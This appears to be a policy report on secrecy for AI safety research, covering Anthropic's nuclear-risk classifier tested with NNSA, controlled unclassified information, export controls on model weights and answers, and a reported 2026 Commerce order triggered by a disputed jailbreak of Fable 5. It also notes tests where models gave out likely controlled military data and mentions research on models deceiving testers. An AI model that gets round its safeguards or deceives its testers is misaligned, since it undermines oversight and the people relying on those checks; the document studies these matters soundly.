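Anthropic used NNSA's list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. To test it, the company needed conversations that both sides could see, but NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic wanted to keep its users' conversations private. They used synthetic prompts instead. Anthropic generated more than 300 of them, starting from examples NNSA had supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts, some harmful and some benign, through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked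 that the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Anthropic published the results in August 2025. On the synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms on the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. It missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) initially misreported as false alarms before correcting the error.

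These three numbers are enough to work out the make-up of the test. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then:

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962

This gives an h of about 0.73, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If the test used 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 benign prompts, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The true rate of false alarms on prompts like these could be as high as 3.6% and still produce that result one time in twenty. Real traffic is also very different from the test, because hardly anyone who talks to Claude is trying to build a bomb. Suppose 100,000 people ask about nuclear subjects and ten of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 94.8% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag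 nine or ten of the dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of its real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in practice, but its announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic.

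In the announcement's one example of a success, the classifier caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic employees who were testing Claude and didn't know about the classifier. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the employees weren't writing prompts for the classifier. But a real weapons developer, unlike these employees, would try to sound harmless.

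### The objection that Claude has no secrets to give away

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. According to the institute, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude wasn't trained on nuclear secrets, it can't reveal any and the classifier is pointless.

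In its announcement of the classifier, Anthropic argues that developers need to watch for dangerous technical knowledge as models become more capable. This argument doesn't require Claude to have seen a secret, and the history of Restricted Data supports it. Morland and Phillips had no secret documents, yet both produced work that the government considered secret, so a model trained only on public text might do the same. A classifier can also be useful even if the model knows nothing secret, because it can flag a user who is trying to build a weapon.

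Khlaaf's objection is harder to answer as a point about evidence. NNSA knows what Claude could and couldn't do in the classified tests, but the public doesn't, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier guards against an existing danger or a possible future one. Anthropic also has an interest in customers believing that its safeguards matter.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check that Anthropic's percentages are consistent with each other and test how Claude responds to questions about nuclear subjects, but they can't check much else. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but this does not give independent researchers the indicators, the test prompts or the flagged conversations. Even with the prompts, a researcher without a clearance might be unable to tell whether NNSA had labelled the difficult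 ones correctly.

The two partners also have trouble checking each other. NNSA's specialists know what a dangerous conversation would contain, but they tested the classifier on invented prompts, not users' conversations. Anthropic's staff can look at users' conversations, but they don't know what NNSA had to leave off the list of indicators. If the specialists omitted an indicator because it was itself classified, a user could ask Claude about that subject without triggering the classifier. Anthropic's staff would see nothing wrong with the conversation, and NNSA would never see it. To find such a mistake, someone would need both the right clearance and access to the conversations the classifier had passed as harmless.

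### Other companies, and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a comparable nuclear test of another company's model. OpenAI works closely with the nuclear weapons laboratories, but mostly as a supplier. Its reasoning models run on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos, to speed up national security research (NNSA, 2025). OpenAI says that researchers at the laboratories also evaluate its models' answers and send feedback. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that some OpenAI researchers have clearances and advise on AI safety. None of this is a systematic test of whether the models reveal secrets.

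OpenAI tested the nuclear knowledge of its 2024 model o1 without using classified information. Nine specialists questioned a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the company also used difficult questions based on unclassified but potentially sensitive material. A company can report more about this kind of test than about one that uses classified information, but the test can't show whether an answer matches a real secret.

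It is unclear whether Anthropic's own arrangement will continue. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that in February 2026 President Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately, after Anthropic refused to drop its conditions on military use. An NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (*Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*). Neither side appears to have announced whether the review ended the nuclear tests. The order did not end all classified work with the company, since the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* described recent cooperation on cyber security in June 2026.

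That month NNSA (2026) also announced a cloud computing environment for Secret Restricted Data, developed with Amazon Web Services. NNSA described it as a way to modernise its computing, but a shared system could also make it easier to test models from several companies.

Smaller developers may need the government's help most. Zhang and Henderson point out that private conversations with the government might work for a handful of large companies, but that smaller ones need a clear process for having their models evaluated. They want the government to say when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets and how developers should test for such problems. This is most urgent for open-weight models, because developers can't take back released weights if they later learn that the weights contain Restricted Data.

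## Controlled unclassified information and the dispute over restricting open research

The unclassified nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act protects is one category of CUI, but most of the others have nothing to do with weapons. In 2019 they included "Pesticide Producer Survey" and "Campaign Funds", according to *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), a report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government.

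CUI replaced labels that agencies had devised themselves, such as "For Official Use Only" and "Sensitive But Unclassified". A 2009 review found more than 100 such categories, many without a clear public definition, according to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*. President Obama called the result an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" in Executive Order 13556, published in the Federal Register as *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010).

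### What makes information CUI

An agency can designate a document as CUI only if the document fits a category in the CUI registry, a public list kept by the National Archives that gives the laws or policies behind each category. The order forbids officials to designate information if there is significant doubt about whether it qualifies.

The rules for handling CUI depend on the authority behind each category. Some laws require protection without specifying how to provide it. Information under these laws is "CUI Basic", which has one standard set of rules. Other laws include their own handling rules, and information under them is "CUI Specified". Holders follow those rules and use the Basic ones to fill any gaps. Specified rules can be stricter than Basic ones or simply different.

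The regulation binds federal agencies directly and binds universities and companies through agreements, usually a clause in a contract or grant. An agency can also send CUI to an outsider without an agreement if its mission requires it, but then the agency can only encourage the recipient to protect the information.

### One dataset, from contract to release

Suppose the Defense Department pays a university laboratory to write 400 questions that test whether AI models can find flaws in a military drone's software. The dataset can be CUI even though the researchers write it, because they write it for the department. It would most likely fall under Controlled Technical Information, a category that includes research with a military or space application.

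A set of general biology questions for a civilian agency would be harder to fit into a CUI category. The agency might reasonably fear that AI companies would train their models on published questions and spoil the test, but that fear doesn't justify a CUI marking unless a category in the registry covers the questions.

Controlled Technical Information is CUI Specified, so the banner on each page must include the category as well as the word "CUI" or "CONTROLLED". The document must also identify the agency that designated it. Where feasible, the department must give a date or event that ends the control. The Code of Federal Regulations requires that any authorised holder be able to verify such an event, and the drone's retirement from service might qualify.

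Laboratory staff must then keep the questions in a controlled space or behind at least one physical barrier, and make sure printers and copiers don't retain them. Computers that store, process or send the questions must meet SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has 110 security requirements, including multi-factor logins, activity logs and encryption.

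These rules complicate the use of a dataset meant for testing AI models. ISOO's March notice bars agencies from putting CUI or classified information into AI systems that don't meet the standards for protecting it. The laboratory has much the same problem, because a company that runs a model on its own servers would be processing the questions. The researchers would need a version of the model on a system that meets the standard, or an open-weight model on their own secure machines. They might be unable to test some of the models the department most wants to know about.

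The Defense Department also wants evidence that its contractors follow the standard, which it seeks through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 2 of the certification tracks SP 800-171, and many contractors would have needed an independent assessor from 10 November 2026. In July the department suspended that requirement after government research suggested that it would drive many businesses out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Alspach (2026) reported in *CMMC* that contractors must still protect CUI and that the department can still require them to assess themselves.

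A task force is reviewing the scheme. By September it had received more than 1,100 responses, and over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). EDUCAUSE, an association for technology staff in higher education, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). For now, the department relies on the laboratory's own security assessment, backed by some government-led checks.

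Suppose a researcher at another university wants to look for mistakes in the questions. She doesn't need a security clearance, but her access must further a "lawful Government purpose", an activity that the government authorises or recognises as within its legal powers or those of certain outside bodies. Checking the questions at the department's request would easily qualify. A sceptic who wants to write a critical paper about the test has a much weaker claim. The laboratory needs the department's permission to impose extra limits on who sees the dataset, and the department can use only limits from the registry. The CUI rules also allow agencies to share with foreign bodies, though export law may separately require a licence for such military material.

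Any passage in the researchers' write-up that restates or paraphrases a controlled question is also CUI. An overall score might not be CUI if it reveals nothing controlled. Once the end date on the dataset arrives, holders can treat it as decontrolled without asking anyone, but this does not clear it for publication. If someone leaks the questions before then, the laboratory must keep protecting its copy.

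### The 1985 directive

The laboratory in this example knowingly took on controlled work for a military customer. The dispute over CUI is mostly about ordinary university research, which agencies fund expecting researchers to publish it. A Cold War directive was supposed to keep such work open.

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from US universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson of Cornell University studied the problem and concluded in 1982 that most university research should be completely open and that some clearly required classification. It also identified a small "gray area" in which limited restrictions short of classification were appropriate.

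President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), of September 1985, did not adopt the grey area between open and classified research. Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at a college, university or laboratory, the government is to classify it. Agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report such research if it is unclassified, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

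The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001, as did the Defense Department in 2010. JASON noted that much of the directive's wording is now in the federal rules on government contracts.

The directive defines "fundamental research" as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so it does not cover an AI company's internal red-teaming. A university uplift study on an ordinary federal grant would probably qualify, even though its subject is dangerous.

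### Whether CUI undoes the directive

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) closely resembles the middle level between open and classified research that Reagan's policy left out. In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities, asked JASON whether NSF should control some of that research. JASON thought CUI worked for medical records, student files and similar material, but found it "ill-suited" to fundamental research. It recommended strict control of narrow areas through classification, and advised NSF to discourage new CUI categories that would create an intermediate level of control.

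In principle, the two policies can coexist. Every category in the registry needs some legal authority, and the version JASON examined had no category for academic research as such. But it did have one for "Export Controlled Research", described so vaguely that it could apply to almost any systematic study. JASON also reported that some agencies had added limits on publication or foreign participants to university awards, despite the directive.

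The definition of fundamental research makes such limits hard to challenge. Under the export rules, research stops being fundamental once the researchers accept certain restrictions on publishing it. An agency that imposes such a restriction can therefore argue that it hasn't restricted fundamental research, because the project no longer counts as fundamental. This seems only to relabel the restricted work. The directive was meant to stop agencies from restricting open research without classifying it, and it offers little protection if accepting a restriction removes a project from its scope.

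Fundamental research is exempt from export controls, but JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) warned that a project loses this exemption if its researchers accept limits on publication or on the nationality of participants. If the subject is on an export-control list, explaining the work to a foreign student in the same laboratory could then be a crime. This matters a great deal in computer science, where, by JASON's figures, nearly four in five full-time graduate students at US universities in 2015 were international (45,970, compared with 12,539 Americans).

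NSF commissioned the 2024 study partly because the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had given it new duties to protect CUI. JASON again endorsed the directive's principles but was more willing to accept controls. It proposed them for "highly sensitive" projects, where researchers can already show that releasing information would have a significant, direct and predictable effect on national security. It still called CUI "a rather blunt and ineffective tool" for research security in general.

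JASON's case was partly legal. The CUI rules mainly describe information that the government shares with outsiders, whereas a grant pays researchers to discover something new, and they usually own the results. JASON doubted that NSF could designate a discovery as CUI before it was made, though it admitted that it had no legal expertise and that NSF needed a lawyer's opinion. This doubt applies less to a contract like the one for the drone questions, because the regulation expressly includes information created on an agency's behalf.

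JASON also argued that secrecy lets bad ideas survive. Its example was the invisibility cloak, which some physicists hoped to build from materials that bend light around an object. A working cloak would have had military uses. Open research showed that large cloaks weren't feasible, and some of that work later helped engineers design antennas for 5G phones. If the government had restricted the research early, a smaller group might have kept spending money on cloaks, and the antennas might have come later.

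Broad lists of sensitive subjects don't solve the problem either. The Department of Energy keeps such a list for its own laboratories, but JASON found that researchers could describe some projects as either robotics or AI, and only one of those labels brought extra controls. JASON preferred to judge each project separately, partly by how close the work was to a usable technology.

That test suits materials science better than some AI safety research. A new material may need years of development and a factory before an army can use it, whereas a method for getting past a model's safeguards can work on the day someone publishes it. JASON allowed for rare cases in which early research needs protection, but such cases might be common in red-teaming.

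Instead of CUI, JASON suggested that NSF negotiate any restrictions in the terms of each award. This would be more flexible, and the terms could change as the research did. JASON noted that such terms "do not create CUI", but it did not discuss how this could leave researchers with less recourse. A researcher who thinks a CUI marking is wrong can use the challenge procedure, with protection from retribution, while one who objects to a clause in her grant may be able to complain only to the agency that wrote it. JASON's alternative is also hard to reconcile with the 1985 directive, since it too restricts university research without classifying it.

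### Weapons tests and Congress

The most serious charge against CUI is that officials have used it to hide failures. Sokolski (2023), in *Over-classification*, wrote that the Pentagon had improperly used the marking to keep otherwise public weapons-test results from Congress, including unfavourable missile-test results. The Senate Armed Services Committee responded by questioning whether the marking was necessary at all.

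If this happened, officials broke the programme's rules. Under Obama's order, a CUI marking does not affect whether an agency must disclose something to Congress, and agencies don't need a written agreement to share CUI with a congressional committee. Sokolski is one critic, writing in an essay that argues for reform, but his account fits a wider pattern of careless marking. In September 2026, almost sixteen years after Obama set out to end inconsistent CUI markings, defence contractors were still complaining about them, according to SC Media.

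The public is in a weaker position than Congress. Outsiders can't request a report they have never heard of, and the insiders who can challenge its marking may work for the office it embarrasses. An agency that bought a faulty AI system could hide an evaluation of it in the same way.

### The case for a middle tier

Supporters of CUI argue that without a middle tier, an official with a sensitive document would have to publish it, classify it or invent a marking. Classification would shut out almost everyone who works at a university or an AI company. Steven Aftergood, who wrote the newsletter *Secrecy News*, reported in 2010 that the new system was expected to make sharing easier, because one standard marking under outside oversight would replace the improvised ones.

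The rules lean towards sharing. An official should not add a limit on access if they still have significant doubts about it after consulting agency policy. NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators, whatever its marking, shows how useful a document can be when experts without clearances can read it.

The same features make CUI a poor barrier against a foreign government. JASON pointed out that agencies may share CUI Basic with foreign bodies, sometimes without a formal agreement. It doubted that the controls would stop a determined rival. CUI is most useful for material like the drone dataset, which a modest number of known people need to use and which the government might otherwise classify. It is much harder to defend for a university study that would otherwise be public, because it only reduces how many people can read and check the work.

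Britain's nearest equivalent to CUI is OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The British government classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, and almost everything civil servants produce is OFFICIAL. They add the SENSITIVE marking when a leak could do more serious damage and only people with a need to know should see the material. Those people normally need only basic employment checks. Unlike CUI, the marking is part of the classification system, and officials apply it by judging the likely harm, without having to find a legal category for the information. It doesn't exempt a document from Britain's Freedom of Information Act. The AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, is part of a government department, so its unpublished results would be at least OFFICIAL.

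## Export controls on technical information and on AI models

A company that never works for the government can mostly ignore classification and CUI, but not export controls. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that civil liability is strict, so a company can face a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake about whether its information is on a control list.

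### What counts as an export

The State Department's ITAR controls "technical data", information needed to design, develop, produce or operate something on the US Munitions List, such as a missile. The Commerce Department's EAR controls "technology", information necessary to develop, produce or use an item the regulations cover. Commerce's list includes advanced chips, encryption products and some tools for breaking into computers.

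A finding can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Listed technology may need a licence for some countries but not others. Unlisted technology usually needs one only if it is going to an embargoed country or is for a prohibited user or use.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a person "releases" technology by letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or by describing it to them in speech or writing. A release inside the United States is a deemed export to the foreign person's home country. Under the EAR, that country is based on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, whereas ITAR counts every citizenship they have ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. A Russian-born engineer who is now a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian under the EAR,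 but both Canadian and Russian under ITAR. If she gets a US green card, she is no longer a foreign person under either.

The EAR's deemed-export rule covers technology and source code (the instructions programmers write) but not object code (the compiled version a computer runs).

### Why publishing can free a finding

Information stops being subject to the EAR once it is "published", meaning that the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion for fundamental research applies only if the researchers intend to publish their results.

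Suppose an American researcher finds a way to make a model write hacking tools, and her method counts as listed technology. If she posts it online, the EAR no longer applies, and readers in every country can use it. If she emails it to one colleague in Paris and otherwise keeps it secret, she has exported it and may need a licence. Exempting the wider disclosure makes some sense, because a licence can't control what everyone already has, and requiring a licence to publish would be a prior restraint.

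The email would be fine if the colleague were a co-author or a journal's reviewer and she intended to publish the method. This dependence on intention causes trouble for AI safety research. Under a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, a result becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher or company decides to keep it restricted. A team that withholds an attack method because it is an information hazard therefore loses the exclusion, and its foreign reviewers may need a licence to check the work. If the team publishes a paper without the method, the exclusion covers only what was published. Withholding can move a finding into the export-controlled tier only if the rules cover its subject.

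Research can still qualify for the exclusion after some kinds of review. A team that voluntarily shows its paper to the US government before publication is still treated as intending to publish, provided it follows the outcome of the review. The exclusion applies only to results, so if a company lends the team a controlled document to work from, the document stays controlled.

ITAR is stricter than the EAR because its "public domain" exclusion covers only information released through listed channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and fundamental research at universities. A company's open research could therefore fall outside the EAR and still be subject to ITAR.

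Britain and the European Union also control technology that leaves their territory, but neither has a general equivalent of the deemed-export rule. A French researcher in London can usually discuss controlled technology with her British colleagues without a licence. The EU's research exemption covers only "basic scientific research", which excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal. Much red-teaming would not qualify, even if the researchers meant to publish it.

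### Bernstein and the right to publish code

The EAR's exclusion for published information has exceptions for some encryption software and for certain computer files used to make guns. Encryption source code can be subject to the EAR in electronic form but not in a printed book, a distinction that dates from a dispute in the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. Encryption was then on the Munitions List, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to export either the program or the paper. He sued in 1995, and in *Bernstein v. United States* the government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers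 write source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians write equations. It held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had no clear criteria for refusing a licence and could delay a decision indefinitely.

The decision has less legal force than its fame suggests, because the court withdrew it later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before that happened, and a judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

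Even so, the reasoning would help a researcher who wanted to publish a red-teaming method, because other researchers would read the method to learn from it. It would help someone publishing model weights much less, because people run weights but rarely read them. The objection to licensing without criteria or deadlines could apply to both.

### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the Commerce list. The threshold was 10^26 training operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send closed weights to most destinations. The rule also covered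 some weights trained abroad on controlled chips, and it still applied to them after fine-tuning.

The exemption for open weights worked like the exclusion for published information. A company could publish its model weights without a licence, but it might need one to share unpublished weights with a single foreign partner.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, Commerce had still not taken the formal steps to do so, and the rule was legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both describe the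 rule as rescinded. Companies that relied on the announcement face a small risk. The government has five years to pursue a violation, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, and its policy could change in that time.

### Whether a model's answers can be exports

A foreign engineer may be able to get controlled technical information by asking a model questions, without having its weights. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers, with help from an expert who used to decide which items fell under ITAR. According to Just Security, every model produced information in at least one category of the Munitions List that would probably count as controlled technical data. The testers asked straightforward questions and didn't try to get past the models' safeguards.

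The institute acknowledges that nobody built anything to find out whether the answers were right. It also withheld the categories it tested to avoid providing a guide to evading the rules, so outsiders can't check the expert's judgement. The result is therefore a sign that the problem exists, but it gives little indication of its size.

The legal argument is fairly strong because both regimes define controlled information by its content, so it shouldn't matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Both regimes exclude public information, but a developer may not be able to rely on that exclusion just because its model learned from public text. As with Restricted Data, a model can combine public facts into something new, and an answer sent to one user isn't a publication. It is less clear who the exporter is. Just Security's article concludes that it is probably the company that runs the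 model, since the foreign user only receives the answer.

No company could fully comply with the rules under this reading. Classifying one piece of information can take an expert hours, and whether it can be shared depends on the recipient's nationality, which users can lie about. A company could make its model refuse every question about aerospace, chips and advanced manufacturing, but the model would be useless to many legitimate customers.

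Staff at AI companies often work with versions of a model that have no safeguards yet. If a foreign employee on the red team gets such a model to explain a missile guidance system, the company may have made a deemed export to that employee.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the government went much further than controlling weights or particular answers. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 for selected organisations and a closely related public version, Fable 5, with safeguards to stop it from carrying out cybersecurity tasks.

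On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it needs a licence from that moment on. Commerce had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg News obtained a copy of Lutnick's letter, and News Times carried its account in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

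The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for all users that evening.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The list included more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

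Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

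### The government's reasons and the critics' replies

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause of the controls was a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had reportedly found. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

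Anthropic gave a very different account, saying that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point about other models in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

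Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the government hasn't published its evaluation. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor. The government was already in a separate legal fight with the company, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, does such assessments, but he didn't describe its findings.

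The critics object to the procedure as much as to the decision. Commerce had no public criteria for restricting a model, and Anthropic had no formal way to contest the evidence. The Atlantic Council's article proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, send it to Congress within 48 hours, and renew any emergency order after 30 days. Kessler was not persuaded that more regulation would improve security. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

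### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which lets the Commerce Secretary control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The section expressly allows interim controls by letter, which helps the government's case. But according to the text on govinfo, it applies only to technology that several agencies have first identified through a process with public notice and comment.

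Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't need one. That may be true of such letters in general, but it doesn't explain how the models became an identified technology under section 4817.

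Section 4817 also bars controls on items that another law protects, including "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard essay describes this protection as limiting sanctions but not the EAR, although section 4817 incorporates it by reference. A court would still have to decide whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

The other power, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users from listed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* sets a presumption of denial for these applications, so Anthropic had little reason to expect a licence. Commerce could argue that a worldwide ban was necessary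 because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account that appears to be Canadian. That argument is reasonable for anonymous customers but weak for a Canadian whom Anthropic has employed for years in San Francisco.

Both powers also require an export, and it is doubtful that using a model over the internet is one, because the user receives answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that House members thought Commerce lacked that power.

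The government's best reply may be to cite distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access begins to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. Commerce could also have argued that particular answers were controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter named the models, not specific answers.

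The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who could access the weights themselves. Even in their case, Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use, and the definition of "technology" includes that requirement.

No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As with *Bernstein* and the hydrogen bomb article, the government relented before a higher court could settle the matter. Commerce can therefore send another such letter, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department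 has "tools" at its disposal.

### Safety teams with foreign members

The order cut off access to the models for some of the people best placed to fix them. Rozenshtein warned that controls on weights could shut out researchers whom Anthropic needed to solve the problem the government was worried about. Under a partial exemption from 26 to 30 June, Anthropic's foreign staff could work on Mythos 5 without a licence but not on Fable 5, although the dispute was about Fable 5's safeguards.

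A company can prepare for ordinary deemed-export problems with a technology control plan, which universities and defence contractors already use. The plan sets out who may open which files and provides for usage logs on internal models, staff training and audits. A safety team could also decide early which results it intends to publish and record that decision, since the fundamental research exclusion depends on the intent to publish. It would need to check any results it plans to withhold against the control lists before a foreign colleague sees them.

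None of this would have helped much on 12 June, when nationality alone determined who needed a licence. A company can limit the damage from another such order by making sure that enough US citizens and permanent residents can repair each safeguard. This is harder for a small team, and it leaves fewer people to check the repair.

Reviewers abroad are even more exposed to these controls. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. While the order was in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute test whether a fix had worked.

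## Voluntary secrecy among researchers and AI companies

Researchers can keep a finding secret without an order, a marking or a licence. At a university, the authors usually decide, sometimes after a journal or the government asks them to reconsider, as happened with the H5N1 bird flu papers in 2011. At a company, managers decide, because the company normally owns what its staff discover, and they can enforce secrecy through employment contracts, non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law. In general, nobody has to record a reason for the decision or set a date to review it.

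Some organisations review their research before sharing it. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes a Google policy from that year. Under the policy, Google generally shared its research but first considered how people might abuse it. Reviewers weighed the likely benefit against the harm, and looked at how unusual the work was and what could reduce the risk.

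Most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is subject only to voluntary secrecy, if any. A study of why a model deceives its testers rarely concerns anything on a control list. Universities and companies do much of this work without government contracts, and they publish a great deal of it. When they withhold something for safety reasons, it is often because they worry that a technique for understanding or steering a model will also help someone build a more powerful one.

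### What researchers hold back

Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that a team can vary what it releases, when, and to whom. The simplest way to limit what is released is redaction. A team can describe a result but leave out the method, as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed operational detail from their biology study. It can withhold data, such as the test questions, or numbers, such as a safeguard's failure rate on real traffic. It can also hide that the result exists.

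Delaying publication is common in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public after the maker has had time to write a fix. Researchers can also share the full result privately with people who can check it or act on it, such as another company's security team.

Outsiders often can't tell this kind of caution from ordinary practice. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that most AI laboratories don't consistently publish the models, data and code needed to repeat their work, often for practical or commercial reasons.

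### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

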